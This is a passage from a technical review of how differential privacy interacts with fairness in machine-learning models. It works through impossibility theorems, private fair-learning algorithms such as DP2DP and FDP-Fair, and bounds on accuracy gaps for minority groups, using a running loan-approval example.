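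Suppose the lender approves 50% of the large group and 40% of the small one, and their overfitting gaps are 5 and 8 points. The ratios of approval rate to gap are 10 and 5, so the small group gets half as much benefit for its exposure. Halving the small group's gap would equalise the ratios, but so would doubling the large group's, which would help neither group. The criterion also conflicts with demographic parity unless the two gaps are equal.

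Naidu tested the ratio with DP-SGD on four datasets, using 50 seeds each. On Adult, with groups defined by race, the demographic parity gap was smallest at ε = 5 and ε = 10, while the groups' ratios were closest without privacy. On COMPAS, the demographic parity gap hardly changed with ε, but the groups' ratios differed consistently at ε = 1 and above. Naidu interprets this as a double disadvantage for African Americans, who had greater exposure and worse predictions. The ratio is hard to interpret on COMPAS because a positive prediction means predicted re-arrest, which is a harm.

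At ε = 0.1, the measure stops working. Private training almost eliminates overfitting, so both gaps fall below the minimum value and the ratio becomes a multiple of the approval rate. The audit also requires the lender to release each group's training accuracy. Those figures come directly from the private records, so releasing them requires adding noise and using part of the privacy budget.

### Labels, tuning and small datasets

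The methods need group labels at different points and protect different things.

| Method | Does training use group labels? | Does the decision use them? | What DP protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Lagrangian dual | Yes | No | Group label only |
| DPSGD-F | Yes | No | Whole record |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | No | No | Whole record |
| Equalized-odds adjustment of a model trained on AIM data | In calibration | Yes | Whole record, if the calibration data are private too |

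A lender that has never recorded race would have to start collecting it to use most of these methods. DP limits what the trained model reveals about the race labels, but it doesn't protect the lender's database from theft. Esipova and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer methods that don't need the labels.

Tuning also increases the privacy loss, but the reported ε often leaves this out. The Lagrangian method adds two clipping lengths, a maximum multiplier and a step size to the usual settings, and DPSGD-Global-Adapt adds four of its own. Each combination of settings that the lender tries on the private records adds to the total ε. The lender can tune on synthetic records as often as it likes without increasing ε, provided it doesn't use the real ones to choose the winner.

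The evidence also comes from a few small datasets. These experiments repeatedly use COMPAS and Adult, which is drawn from the 1994 US census. A fifth of Angelozzi and Arcolezi's COMPAS data is 1,010 people. If about 600 belong to one group and 400 to the other, and the model gives each group positive predictions about half the time, the measured gap has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Differences between methods are often smaller than that. In Tran and colleagues' tests on COMPAS, the demographic parity gap was 9.2 points with noisy labels and 9.8 with the Lagrangian method, and both figures varied by more than 3 points across the five test splits.

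## Can a private learner be provably fair?

Heuristic methods have no proven limit on the gap between groups. A theorem shows that no learning method can satisfy pure DP, always output a fair model, and be more accurate than a model that gives everyone the same answer. The theorem applies only when δ = 0 and the model must always be fair. Under slightly weaker requirements, several algorithms have proven limits on both ε and the gap.

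### The impossibility theorem

*On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) stated the first version of the theorem, for exactly equal error rates across groups. The learner has the exact population distribution instead of a sample, so a shortage of data can't explain the conflict. *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Agarwal) extended the theorem to approximate fairness and to demographic parity and equalized odds.

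In Agarwal's setting, two populations are adjacent if they differ in at most a fixed share of their members, such as 1%. The learner must satisfy pure DP for some finite ε, however large. It must also output an approximately fair model for every possible population. Agarwal proves that such a learner can output only constant models, which approve everyone or refuse everyone. The proof has four steps:

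1. Take any two populations. A chain of adjacent populations connects them, and if adjacent populations may differ by 1%, a chain of 100 steps is long enough.
2. Under pure DP, a model's probability can shrink by a factor of at most e^ε at each step. If the learner can output a model for one population, it can therefore output that model for every population.
3. The learner may output only fair models, so every model it can output must be fair for every population.
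4. Any model that isn't constant is unfair for some population, so only the constant models remain.

The fourth step needs an unfair population for each non-constant model. If the model's answers vary, it refuses some kind of person in one group and approves some kind of person in the other. (If it gives different answers to two people in the same group, anyone in the other group gets a different answer from one of them.) Suppose it refuses the small-group person and approves the large-group one. Agarwal then builds a population that contains only these two kinds of people:

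| Share of population | Group | Would they repay? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Small | Yes | No |
| 1% | Small | No | No |
| 49% | Large | No | Yes |
| 1% | Large | Yes | Yes |

The true-positive rate is 0% in the small group and 100% in the large one, and the false-positive and approval rates also differ by 100 points. No gap can be larger, so allowing a gap of 5 or even 50 points doesn't help the learner. The theorem therefore covers approximate fairness too.

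Agarwal also found a mistake in Cummings and colleagues' proof. They built a similar population and concluded that the groups' true-positive rates were 1/4 − τ and 1/4 + τ, for a small number τ. Those figures look like shares of the whole population. Within each group, the model approves everyone who would repay, so both rates are 100% and the model satisfies equal opportunity. Agarwal's proof shows that the result they were trying to prove is still correct.

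### What the theorem depends on

The theorem requires the learner to be fair in every possible run, however unlikely. Agarwal notes that it also holds for finite datasets. Any set of 12,000 records can be turned into any other by replacing at most 12,000 of them. If replacing one record changes the probability of any model by a factor of at most e^0.1 (ε = 0.1), a model with a 50% chance on one dataset has a chance of at least e^−1200 × 50% on any other, or about 10⁻⁵²¹. The theorem treats a learner as unfair if it outputs an unfair model with even that probability. A lender could reasonably accept a much larger risk, and Agarwal suggests studying learners that are fair with high probability.

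The second step of the proof fails if δ > 0, because a model's probability can then fall to zero. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a model that the learner outputs with probability 50% on one dataset can have probability zero on another that differs in 109 records, less than 1% of the lender's data. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) objects that the theorem covers only pure DP, which developers rarely use. DP-SGD, for example, needs δ > 0.

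The learner must also be fair for every conceivable population, including the one in the table, where the model is right about only 2% of people. A lender knows its applicants are very different from that population. Agarwal leaves open whether a similar theorem holds when the learner has to handle only realistic populations.

Finally, the proof assumes that each model gives each person a definite answer. A model that decides at random could approve some people with probability 50% and others with probability 55%. Its approval rates for any two groups would differ by at most 5 percentage points in any population, but it would hardly be more accurate than a constant model.

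### When equal opportunity alone is too expensive

For some populations, equal opportunity rules out a useful model even without privacy. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, prove this and give an example, restated here for 160 loan applicants:

| | Group A, no savings | Group A, savings | Group B, no savings | Group B, savings |
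|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Would repay | 27 | 15 | 30 | 32 |

If the lender approved everyone, it would be right about 104 of the 160 applicants, or 65%. Only group A's applicants without savings are more likely to default than repay. If the lender refused them, it would be right about 110 applicants (69%), but it would approve only 15 of the 42 people in group A who would repay, compared with all 62 such people in group B.

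To restore equal opportunity, the lender would have to refuse people in group B who would probably repay. Each percentage-point cut in both groups' true-positive rates adds 0.09 correct decisions in group A and removes at least 0.41 in group B. Approving everyone is therefore the most accurate policy that satisfies equal opportunity exactly.

This can happen only if applicants with the same details sometimes have different outcomes. If an applicant's details determined the outcome, some model would predict every outcome correctly and so satisfy equal opportunity.

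Pinzón and colleagues show that exact equal opportunity makes a useful model impossible for certain populations, but a small tolerance removes the problem. If the lender allows a gap of 10 points, it can refuse a few people in group A and be right 65.6% of the time. Under Agarwal's conditions, a useful model is impossible for every population, at any tolerance below 100 points. In the earlier table of 120 applicants, the lender's model satisfied equal opportunity and was right 80% of the time, compared with 57% for approving everyone. Equal opportunity alone therefore allows a useful model there, but a learner that met Agarwal's conditions could not have produced it.

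### Fair with high probability

Cummings and colleagues also proved that a probably approximately correct (PAC) learner can be private and approximately fair with high probability. Given enough data, a PAC learner will probably output a model almost as good as the best one available. The researchers gave an efficient algorithm that is private, approximately fair with high probability, and accurate.

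This can work even with pure DP if the lender uses the exponential mechanism, which earlier chose an income cut-off with few mistakes. Suppose the lender has 1,000 candidate models and gives each a penalty that combines its mistakes and its fairness gap, scaled so that one record changes the penalty by at most 1. At ε = 1, the chance that the mechanism picks a model whose penalty is more than 100 above the lowest is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Unfair models remain possible, as the theorem requires, but the lender is very unlikely to see one. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) uses exponential sampling in a pure-DP algorithm for criteria that include equalized odds and demographic parity, and also gives an algorithm with δ > 0.

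### Protecting only the group label

Jagielski and colleagues proved limits on the equalized-odds gap for two algorithms that protect each person's group membership. Suppose 6,000 of the lender's 10,000 past applicants in the large group repaid, as did 800 of the 2,000 in the small group.

Their simpler algorithm is a private version of the equalized-odds adjustment described earlier. The lender first trains an ordinary model without using group membership, so this step reveals nothing about anyone's group. It then counts how many people have each combination of group, outcome and prediction, which gives eight counts when there are two groups. Changing one person's group changes two of these counts by 1 each, so adding Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count satisfies pure DP for the group label. The lender then uses the noisy counts to calculate what share of decisions to change at random.

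With probability at least 1 − β, the gap in true-positive rates on the training records exceeds the lender's target by at most

8L / (mε − 4L), where L = ln(4k/β).

Here k is the number of groups, and m is the number of people who repaid in whichever of the two groups has fewer of them. The limit on the false-positive gap uses the number who defaulted instead. With more than two groups, the formula compares each with a reference group. At ε = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit on the gap is 5.2 points for true-positive rates and 3.4 points for false-positive rates, and the error rate is at most 2.0 points higher than with the same adjustment without noise. At ε = 0.1, the limit on the true-positive gap rises to 68 points, so the guarantee is almost useless for a lender of this size.

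The adjusted model may also be less accurate than the best fair model, because the adjustment starts from a model that the lender trained without considering fairness. Jagielski and colleagues' other algorithm aims for accuracy close to that of the best fair model. It runs a game between a Learner and an Auditor. In each round, the Learner picks the model with the lowest total of error and unfairness penalties, and the Auditor raises the penalties on whichever constraints the model violates. The Auditor sees only noisy measurements of the violations, and the Learner chooses its model privately, for example with the exponential mechanism. The final classifier picks one of the Learner's models at random for each decision.

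The limits depend on B, a cap on the Auditor's total penalty. With high probability, the error is at most 2ν above that of the best fair model, and the gap exceeds the target by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. Here ν measures how far the noisy game ends from a true equilibrium. It is proportional to B, so ν = cB, where c shrinks with the square root of the product of the number of records and ε.

| c | B | Extra error, at most | Extra gap, at most |
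|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 10 points | 22 points |
| 0.01 | 10 | 20 points | 12 points |
| 0.001 | 20 | 4 points | 5.2 points |

A larger B improves fairness but reduces accuracy. Without privacy, the lender could avoid this trade-off by running the game for more rounds, but with privacy, each extra round requires more noise in every round. Moving from c = 0.01 to c = 0.001 takes 100 times as much data.

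Jagielski and colleagues tested both algorithms on a dataset of about 2,000 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The adjustment method gave good results at meaningful values of ε. The game needed values of ε too large to offer real protection, although the researchers calculate that ten times as much data would have brought them down to a reasonable level.

The impossibility theorem does not apply to the game because, as Agarwal explains, the game uses δ > 0. Agarwal gives the same reason for the adjustment method, but that method satisfies pure DP. The theorem does not apply to it because its fairness guarantee may fail with probability β and because it protects only the group label.

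### Protecting the whole record

Andrew Lowy, Devansh Gupta and Meisam Razaviyayn, in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, add a fairness penalty to the training loss. Their method, DP-FERMI, works with small batches of records. Their penalty measures how strongly predictions depend on group membership. For demographic parity with two groups, it equals

s(1 − s) · gap² / (r(1 − r)),

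where s is the small group's share of applicants and r is the overall approval rate. The lender's 10-point gap among its 120 new applicants gives a penalty of 0.0056. Halving the gap divides the penalty by four, so the incentive to reduce the gap weakens as the gap narrows. A small group also produces a small penalty. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh and Say and colleagues both point out that DP-FERMI has no proven limit on unfairness. They disagree about what it protects. Say and colleagues describe it as private only for the sensitive attribute, but Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, who ran the method, report that it also has a version that protects every feature.

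Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's own method does have a proven limit for demographic parity. The lender starts with any model trained under DP, such as one from DP-SGD, and adds Laplace noise to each group's measured approval rate. It then randomly changes some decisions to move both rates to their midpoint. If the rates are 50% for the large group and 40% for the small group, it keeps 90% of the large group's approvals and approves 8.3% of the small group's refused applicants, so both rates become 45%. This changes 5% of the decisions in each group, and no method that achieves parity can make the sum of those two percentages smaller.

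However, the method minimises the number of changed decisions, not the number of mistakes. It refuses some approved applicants at random, including those who are almost certain to repay. On the 120 applicants, average accuracy would fall from 80% in both groups to 76.0% in the large group and 76.7% in the small one. The true-positive rates, which were equal, would become 67.5% and 77.1%, so the lender would achieve demographic parity but lose equal opportunity.

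The final gap has a limit because only noise in the measured rates can make the adjustment miss on the training records. If the lender uses ε = 0.1 to measure each group's rate, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's formula limits the expected gap among new applicants to 2.2 points, of which privacy noise accounts for 0.6. With 95% probability, the gap is at most 7.8 points, of which noise accounts for 2.6. Most of each limit comes from sampling error, which a lender without privacy would also face. The sampling part matches the standard formula for a model chosen independently of the records, so the lender should measure the rates on records it didn't use for training.

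Ghoukasian and Asoodeh say that they allow δ > 0 because of the impossibility theorem, but their fairness limit doesn't depend on δ. Their result is compatible with the theorem because the limit may fail with a small probability, since Laplace noise can occasionally be very large. A lender could use δ to remove that risk by cutting off the Laplace curve at 109 records on either side, which makes each measurement (0.1, 10⁻⁶)-DP. The noise then never exceeds 1.1 points for the large group or 5.4 points for the small one, so the gap on the training records is at most 6.5 points in every run. Under pure DP, no useful model can have a limit that always holds.

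Ghoukasian and Asoodeh compared their method with DP-FERMI on Adult and on a dataset of credit-card customers. These are the results at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with DP-FERMI's penalty set so that the two methods had similar accuracy:

| Dataset | Their method: accuracy | Their method: gap | DP-FERMI: accuracy | DP-FERMI: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 77.6% | 0.7 points | 77.7% | 1.8 points |
| Credit card | 78.4% | 0.9 points | 78.5% | 1.9 points |

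DP-FERMI had the smaller gap, but both methods were only slightly more accurate than a model that gives everyone the more common answer, which would be perfectly fair. That model would be about 76% accurate on Adult, where most people earn $50,000 or less, and about 78% accurate on the credit-card data, where most customers did not default. With a lighter penalty, DP-FERMI reached 80.0% accuracy on Adult with a gap of 10.2 points.

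### DP2DP

Say and colleagues' method, DP2DP, also aims for demographic parity and protects whole records. It works in two phases, which use separate records.

In the first phase, the lender trains a private model on applicants whose repayment history it knows. The model estimates each person's probability of repaying. The lender can use DP-SGD or add noise to an existing model.

In the second phase, the lender corrects the model using records without outcomes, because demographic parity doesn't depend on who repaid. It could use records of people it refused in the past, whose repayment it never observed. The lender adds noise to each group's share of these records, then uses noisy gradient steps to find the adjustments that bring the gap down to a target ρ with the least loss of accuracy. The exact objective's gradient jumps at some points, so DP2DP replaces the objective with a smooth approximation.

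For a yes/no decision, the result is a separate cut-off for each group. The lender approves an applicant whose estimated probability of repaying is above

1/2 + τ/(2π) in the large group, and 1/2 − τ/(2π) in the small group,

where π is the share of the applicant's own group and τ is the adjustment from the second phase. If τ = 0.02, the cut-offs are 51.2% and 44%. An applicant with a 47% chance of repaying gets a loan only if they belong to the small group.

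The small group's cut-off moves five times as far because the group is a fifth of the size. With 12,000 applicants, raising the small group's approval rate by one point means approving 20 more people with a 44% chance of repaying, which adds 2.4 expected mistakes. Lowering the large group's rate by one point means refusing 100 people with a 51.2% chance, which also adds 2.4. No other way of dividing the change between the groups would close the gap with fewer mistakes. Unlike making random changes, moving the cut-offs affects only borderline applicants.

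Each person's record appears in only one phase, so the overall ε is the larger of the two phases' values, not their sum. Say and colleagues prove that the expected gap is at most

ρ + C · log(N)/√N,

where N is the number of records in the second phase and C is a constant that doesn't depend on N. The best non-private methods have the same limit without the logarithm. With 100 times as many records, 1/√N falls by a factor of 10. If the lender goes from 2,400 records to 240,000, log(N)/√N falls by a factor of about 6.

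The limit holds however inaccurate the first phase's probabilities are, because the second phase corrects the approval rates directly. It does not guarantee accuracy, since a bad model with equal approval rates would also satisfy it.

The limit also assumes N² gradient steps, or about 5.8 million for 2,400 records. Say and colleagues' experiments used 100 steps and a much sharper approximation. With the multipliers capped at 1, their general formula would then limit the gap only to about 2,000, although no gap can exceed 1. The experiments therefore support the method but don't test the theorem. On Adult, with groups defined by gender and δ = 10⁻⁵, DP2DP made fewer errors than DP-FERMI and an earlier private method at similar or smaller gaps, at both ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. On artificial data with six classes, the private version at ε = 0.46 performed almost as well as the non-private one.

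### Several lenders

Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, consider organisations that want to train a model together without sharing their records. Each organisation sends only noisy summaries to a central server and can choose its own ε and δ. Their method, FDP-Fair, protects whole records. They prove that, with high probability, the trained classifier's demographic parity gap is below a chosen level.

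FDP-Fair uses the same cut-off formula as DP2DP but estimates the quantities in it differently. Each lender splits its records in half. It uses one half to estimate each group's share of applicants, and to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying by averaging over people with similar details. It adds noise to these estimates, and the server pools them across lenders. Each lender then applies the pooled estimates to its other half and counts how many people in each group would pass each possible cut-off. The server combines noisy versions of these counts to find the cut-offs.

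FDP-Fair arranges the range of scores as a binary tree, in which each level halves the intervals of the level above, and adds noise to the count in each interval. One record falls into just one interval at each level, so with 1,024 cut-offs and 10 levels, each interval needs only about 3.2 times as much Gaussian noise as a single count. To find how many people pass a cut-off, the server adds up at most 10 intervals, which brings the total to about 10 times the noise of a single count. Publishing a separate noisy count for every cut-off would take 32 times the noise, since one record can affect all of them. With a million cut-offs, the tree gives roughly 20 times the noise of a single count, while separate counts would give 1,000 times. The noise can make the estimated gap go up where it should go down as the cut-offs move, so a final step smooths out these reversals.

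Xue and Yu also limit how much less accurate the classifier is than the best possible fair one. They split this loss into four costs:

- the difficulty of the classification problem itself
- privacy in estimating the chance of repaying
- fairness without privacy
- privacy in finding the fair cut-offs

This accounting assumes that the chance of repaying changes smoothly with an applicant's details, and it requires enough people with similar details. If the constants that depend on the averaging method are 1, the noise in each local estimate at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ is as large as the contribution of about 42 people. With two columns of data, a lender may have that many similar applicants in its small group. With 20 columns, almost no applicant resembles another, so the lender would have to reduce its data to a few columns first.

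For a single lender, Xue and Yu offer a simpler version, CDP-Fair, which finds the cut-offs without a tree.

### Using group membership in decisions

The table compares the methods. "Extra gap" means the gap beyond the lender's target.

| Method | What DP protects | Criterion | Proven limit on the extra gap | Do decisions use the group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, adjustment | Group label | Equalized odds | Shrinks in proportion to 1/(mε), on training records | Yes |
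| Jagielski and colleagues, game | Group label, or the whole record if the list of models is finite | Equalized odds | (1 + 2ν)/B, on training records | No |
| DP-FERMI | Group label or whole record | Demographic parity in the tests above | None | No |
| Ghoukasian and Asoodeh | Whole record | Demographic parity | Shrinks with 1/√n for each group, plus a smaller term for noise | Yes |
| DP2DP | Whole record | Demographic parity | C · log(N)/√N on average | Yes |
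| FDP-Fair | Whole record, at each lender | Demographic parity | Stays below a chosen level with high probability | Yes |

Most methods with a proven limit on unfairness use each applicant's group as an input to the decision. US law prohibits lenders from using race this way. DP doesn't remove the legal problem, because it protects past applicants' records, not the new applicant's group.

Jagielski and colleagues show that privacy can require more noise when a fair lender can't use group membership. Suppose a useful model's false-positive rates differ between groups by slightly more than the lender tolerates. A lender that can't use group membership has to override some of the model's decisions, for example by refusing a small share of applicants at random. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points, changing one record can alter the lowest achievable error by about 20/n, ignoring constant factors,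 where n is the number of records. A lender that can use group membership can correct the gap directly, and changing one record alters the error by only about 1/n. Hiding one record's influence therefore takes about 20 times as much noise when the lender can't use group membership.

Their game also has tighter guarantees if its models can use group membership and the criterion is only equal false-positive rates. For two groups, the extra gap is then at most 2ν/(B − 1). With c = 0.01 and B = 2, the extra error and the extra gap are each at most 4 percentage points, compared with 20 and 12 for the group-blind version with B = 10. Say and colleagues leave open how to extend DP2DP to decisions that don't use group membership.

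## On what data do privacy and fairness conflict, and on what data do they align?

The impossibility theorem in the previous section applies to learners that must be fair for every possible population, including unrealistic ones. Privacy and fairness can be compatible when fairness is required only on a narrower range of data. *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (2026) gives an example outside machine learning, in which a planner uses people's private locations to decide where to put a shared facility. DP and fairness are incompatible if the planner must be fair on every dataset. If fairness is required only on datasets close to a single-peaked distribution, where people become steadily rarer on either side of one centre, the planner can be fair on those datasets and still protect everyone's location with DP on every dataset.

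For a lender's model, whether privacy and fairness conflict or align depends on how many records and small subgroups the data has, how much details vary within each group, and how closely group membership correlates with other information.

### Larger datasets

With enough records, a private model is about as fair as the same model trained without privacy. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2023) proves this for demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal accuracy.

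A model's confidence margin for a person is its score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so a positive margin means the prediction is correct. If noise moves the model's weights by a distance r, each person's margin changes by at most L·r, where L depends on that person's data. The prediction can therefore change between correct and incorrect only if the margin was within L·r of zero, and a group's accuracy can change by at most the share of its members with margins that small.

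Mangold and colleagues replace this share with a simpler upper limit, r times the group's average of L/|margin|. The same limit covers all four fairness criteria, because each can be written in terms of accuracies within subgroups. Mangold and colleagues measure demographic parity as the difference between a group's approval rate and everyone's. Noise can change that difference by at most χ·r, where χ is the group's average of L/|margin| plus the whole population's average.

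The last step limits r. If the lender trains a regularised convex model and adds Gaussian noise to the finished weights, then with probability at least 1 − ζ,

r ≤ Λ · √(32 · p · ln(1.25/δ) · ln(2/ζ)) / (μnε),

where p is the number of parameters, n the number of records, Λ the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and μ a measure of how steeply the loss curves upwards, which for the lender is the strength of its penalty on large weights. A similar limit holds for DP-SGD on such models. The drift in fairness therefore shrinks in proportion to √p/n. Twice as many records halve it, and four times as many parameters double it. This is faster than √(p/n), the rate given earlier from Yao and Juarez's survey.

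The lender has 12,000 records with 20 columns and uses a penalty of 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸. With 99% probability, r is at most 2.1, so an applicant's score can move by up to that much. This is enough to turn an 89% estimated chance of repaying into 50%, so the limit is almost useless. With 1.2 million records, scores can move by at most 0.021, which changes the estimated chance of repaying by about half a percentage point near the cut-off. If 1% of the large group and 3% of the small group have scores that close to the cut-off, their approval rates can change by at most 1 and 3 points, and the gap between them by at most 4.

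As in the earlier example of output perturbation, the small group can lose more because more of its members are near the cut-off. If everyone's margin were larger than L·r, no prediction would change. However, if scores are spread smoothly across the cut-off, a few people lie arbitrarily close to it and the average of L/|margin| becomes infinite. Mangold and colleagues' experiments use a tighter version of the limit that avoids this problem.

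They trained logistic regression models on CelebA (182,339 training records) and on US census survey data (1,498,050). At ε = 1, the limit on the change in demographic parity was 9.8 percentage points for CelebA and 0.26 points for the census data. For equal opportunity, the limits were 10.4 and 0.17 points. When they trained 100 private models at each setting, the models' fairness varied much less than the limits allowed, but it approached that of the non-private model at about the predicted rate. At ε = 1, the limits became informative only above about 100,000 records.

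The result applies to unfair models as well as fair ones. If the lender's non-private model has a 10-point gap in approval rates and the gap can change by at most 4 points, the private model's gap is between 6 and 14 points. A lender that can't show its model to an auditor could therefore share a private copy, which the auditor could use to estimate how unfair the original is.

To get a model that is both private and fair, the lender has to start from a fair one, for example by adding a convex fairness penalty to its training objective. The limit would then keep the private model close to the fairer original. Mangold and colleagues leave open how to choose the strength of the penalty privately and how to guarantee that the resulting model is accurate. The limit also doesn't cover neural networks, because nobody has a good bound on how far private training moves their parameters.

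### Many small subpopulations

A large dataset doesn't help a minority group made up of many types of people with only a few records each. *How unfair is private learning?* proves that on such data, a private learner that is accurate overall must be much less accurate on the minority.

Like Feldman's theory of memorisation, the theorem divides the population into a few common types and many rare ones. The N rare types form the minority, which is a share p of the population. N grows in proportion to the number of records, so each rare type stays rare however much data the lender collects. All members of a type have the same outcome, and knowing one type's outcome reveals nothing about another's.

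A voting rule shows why the conflict arises. Suppose the lender's 10,000 records from the large group cover ten occupations with 1,000 people each, and everyone in an occupation has the same repayment outcome. For each occupation, the lender takes half the difference between the number who repaid and the number who defaulted, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and approves the occupation if the result is positive. This satisfies pure DP, because replacing one record changes the halved differences by at most 1 in total. The lender makes the wrong decision for an occupation with ℓ records with probability ½·e^(−εℓ/2).

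The table shows the error rate for the small group's 2,000 records by the number of occupations they cover. Without privacy, the error rate would be zero in every row.

| Occupations in the small group | Records in each | Error at ε = 0.1 | Error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 100 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 400 | 5 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 47.6% | 30.3% |

The large group's error rate is practically zero throughout. With 400 occupations and ε = 0.1, the lender misjudges 6.5% of all applicants, all of them in the small group.

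A more sophisticated private rule wouldn't help much. Suppose an occupation has ten records, and it is equally likely that all ten borrowers repaid or that all ten defaulted. In either case, changing five outcomes can produce the same tied data, on which the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1. Under pure DP, changing five records can lower each probability by a factor of at most e^(5ε). The chance of a wrong "no" in the first case and the chance of a wrong "yes" in the second must therefore add up to at least e^(−5ε), so the average error is at least e^(−5ε)/2. The voting rule already achieves this minimum.

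A looser version of the theorem allows δ > 0. If a type has fewer than about (ln 2)/ε records and δ is small enough, any private learner mislabels it with probability above (1 − q)/3, where q is the prior probability of the most likely label. For two equally likely labels, this bound is 1/6. At ε = 0.1, the result applies to types with fewer than six records.

This leads to two theorems about the gap between the minority's error rate and the overall error rate. The first applies when ε is below 1.11, δ is below 0.01, and the learner makes no mistakes on types it has seen more than once. On some data, such a learner has an overall error rate below 2.5% and a minority error rate at least 50 points higher. This result requires more than two possible labels, since guessing between two is right half the time. The second theorem allows some mistakes on common types. With two equally likely outcomes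 and a minority of 20%, its lower bound on the gap approaches 13 points as ε shrinks and the number of rare types grows. Unlike the impossibility theorem, neither result requires pure DP or a learner that is always fair.

Privacy causes only part of the gap. The second theorem assumes that each rare type has at most one record on average. When that average is one, about 37% of the rare types are missing from the data, so even a non-private lender would have to guess for those types and would misjudge about 18% of the minority. A private lender using the voting rule at ε = 0.1 would misjudge about 48%.

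Mangold and colleagues' limit is consistent with these theorems, even though it shrinks as the number of records n grows. Suppose a regularised model has a separate weight for each occupation. The penalty, of strength λ, keeps the weight of an occupation with one record below 1/(λn), while the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of about 12/(λnε) at δ = 10⁻⁸. Both shrink at the same rate as n grows, so the noise stays more than about 12/ε times as large as the weight. More records make the private model fairer only if they add people to existing types instead of adding new types.

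### Fairness through lower accuracy

A lender can narrow the gap by using so much noise that it also makes many errors on the large group. In the example with 400 occupations, cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the large group's error rate from zero to 30% and the small group's from 39% to 50%. The gap between the small group's error rate and the overall rate falls from 32 to 16 points, but the overall rate rises from 6.5% to about a third. *How unfair is private learning?* proves a general version of this trade-off, in which ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

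As a lender raises ε from a very small value, the gap therefore grows while the model learns the common types, then shrinks while it learns the rare ones. The researchers found both phases on artificial data, on CIFAR-10, and on law-school records with a private random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). On CelebA, the gap only shrank as ε rose, because their models were accurate at every ε they tried. They defined the CelebA types by combinations of 11 characteristics, such as hair colour, and counted a type as a minority if it had fewer than 40 test images.

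They then repeated the CelebA analysis with a different set of 11 characteristics. The new types had almost the same distribution of sizes as the old ones, but private training didn't widen the gap for the small ones. The researchers don't establish why. The second set may break the assumption that types are unrelated, because a model can classify a rare type correctly without seeing it if similar, more common types have the same label.

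### Groups with different spreads

The effect of noise also depends on how each group's data are spread out. Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, study this by treating each group as a separate classification problem. Suppose the lender judges each applicant by a single score. In each group, the scores of applicants who would repay and those who would default follow two normal distributions with means d apart and the same standard deviation σ.

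To measure how easy it is to tell the two distributions apart, they use Chernoff information, defined for distributions P₀ and P₁ as

C(P₀, P₁) = −min over u between 0 and 1 of ln ∫ P₀(x)^(1−u) · P₁(x)^u dx.

The best possible classifier has an error rate of at most e^(−C), so a larger C means an easier problem. For the two normal distributions, C = d²/(8σ²). Adding noise of variance η² to everyone's number gives

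C = d² / (8(σ² + η²)).

Nichani and colleagues compare groups by the absolute difference between their values of C, which they call the Chernoff Difference. This difference can behave in three ways as the noise grows. The table shows their example of each, with noise variance rising from 0 to 1. The last column gives the error rate of the best cut-off, which is halfway between the two averages, assuming that half of each group would repay.

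| Case | Group | d | σ | Chernoff information | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 16.5 | 2.43 | 5.76 → 4.93 | 0.03% → 0.08% |
| 1 | Q | 3.3 | 0.55 | 4.50 → 1.05 | 0.1% → 7.4% |
| 2 | P | 5.5 | 3 | 0.42 → 0.38 | 18.0% → 19.2% |
| 2 | Q | 2.4 | 0.25 | 11.52 → 0.68 | 0% → 12.2% |
| 3 | P | 5.5 | 0.85 | 5.23 → 2.20 | 0.06% → 1.8% |
| 3 | Q | 1 | 0.6 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 20.2% → 33.4% |

In Case 1, the difference between the groups grows from 1.26 to 3.88. Both groups are easy to classify without noise, but group Q's numbers lie on a much finer scale, so the same noise blurs them far more. Nearly all the new errors are therefore in Q.

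In Case 2, the difference falls from 11.10 to 0.30. Group Q again has the finer scale, but here Q starts out as the easier group, so the noise removes its advantage. The error gap shrinks from 18 points to 7, but both groups' error rates rise, P's slightly and Q's from almost zero to 12.2%. At a noise variance of about 2.0, the difference reaches zero and both groups have an error rate of 20.4%. Nichani and colleagues call part of this regime "free fairness", because for some levels of accuracy the noisy classifier had a smaller gap than the noise-free one. For a lender that always uses its most accurate cut-off, however, the gap shrinks only because the classifier becomes less accurate for Q.

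In Case 3, adding privacy lowers the Chernoff Difference from 4.9 to 2.1 but widens the gap in error rates from 20 to 32 points. With this cut-off, false positives and false negatives are equally common, so the equal-opportunity gap grows by the same amount. The two measures move in opposite directions because Chernoff information is logarithmic and tracks the ratio between the groups' error rates, which falls from about 330 to 18. Nichani and colleagues point out that their measure is multiplicative and equal opportunity is additive. A developer who cares about gaps in percentage points should therefore not treat a falling Chernoff Difference as an improvement.

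### What the noisy inputs represent

These examples add noise to people's data, whereas DP-SGD adds it to gradients during training. This matters because the formula describes decisions about people whose details are noisy. If the lender added noise only to its training records and saw new applicants' true details, then with enough records it would still find the cut-off halfway between the two averages, and neither group would lose accuracy.

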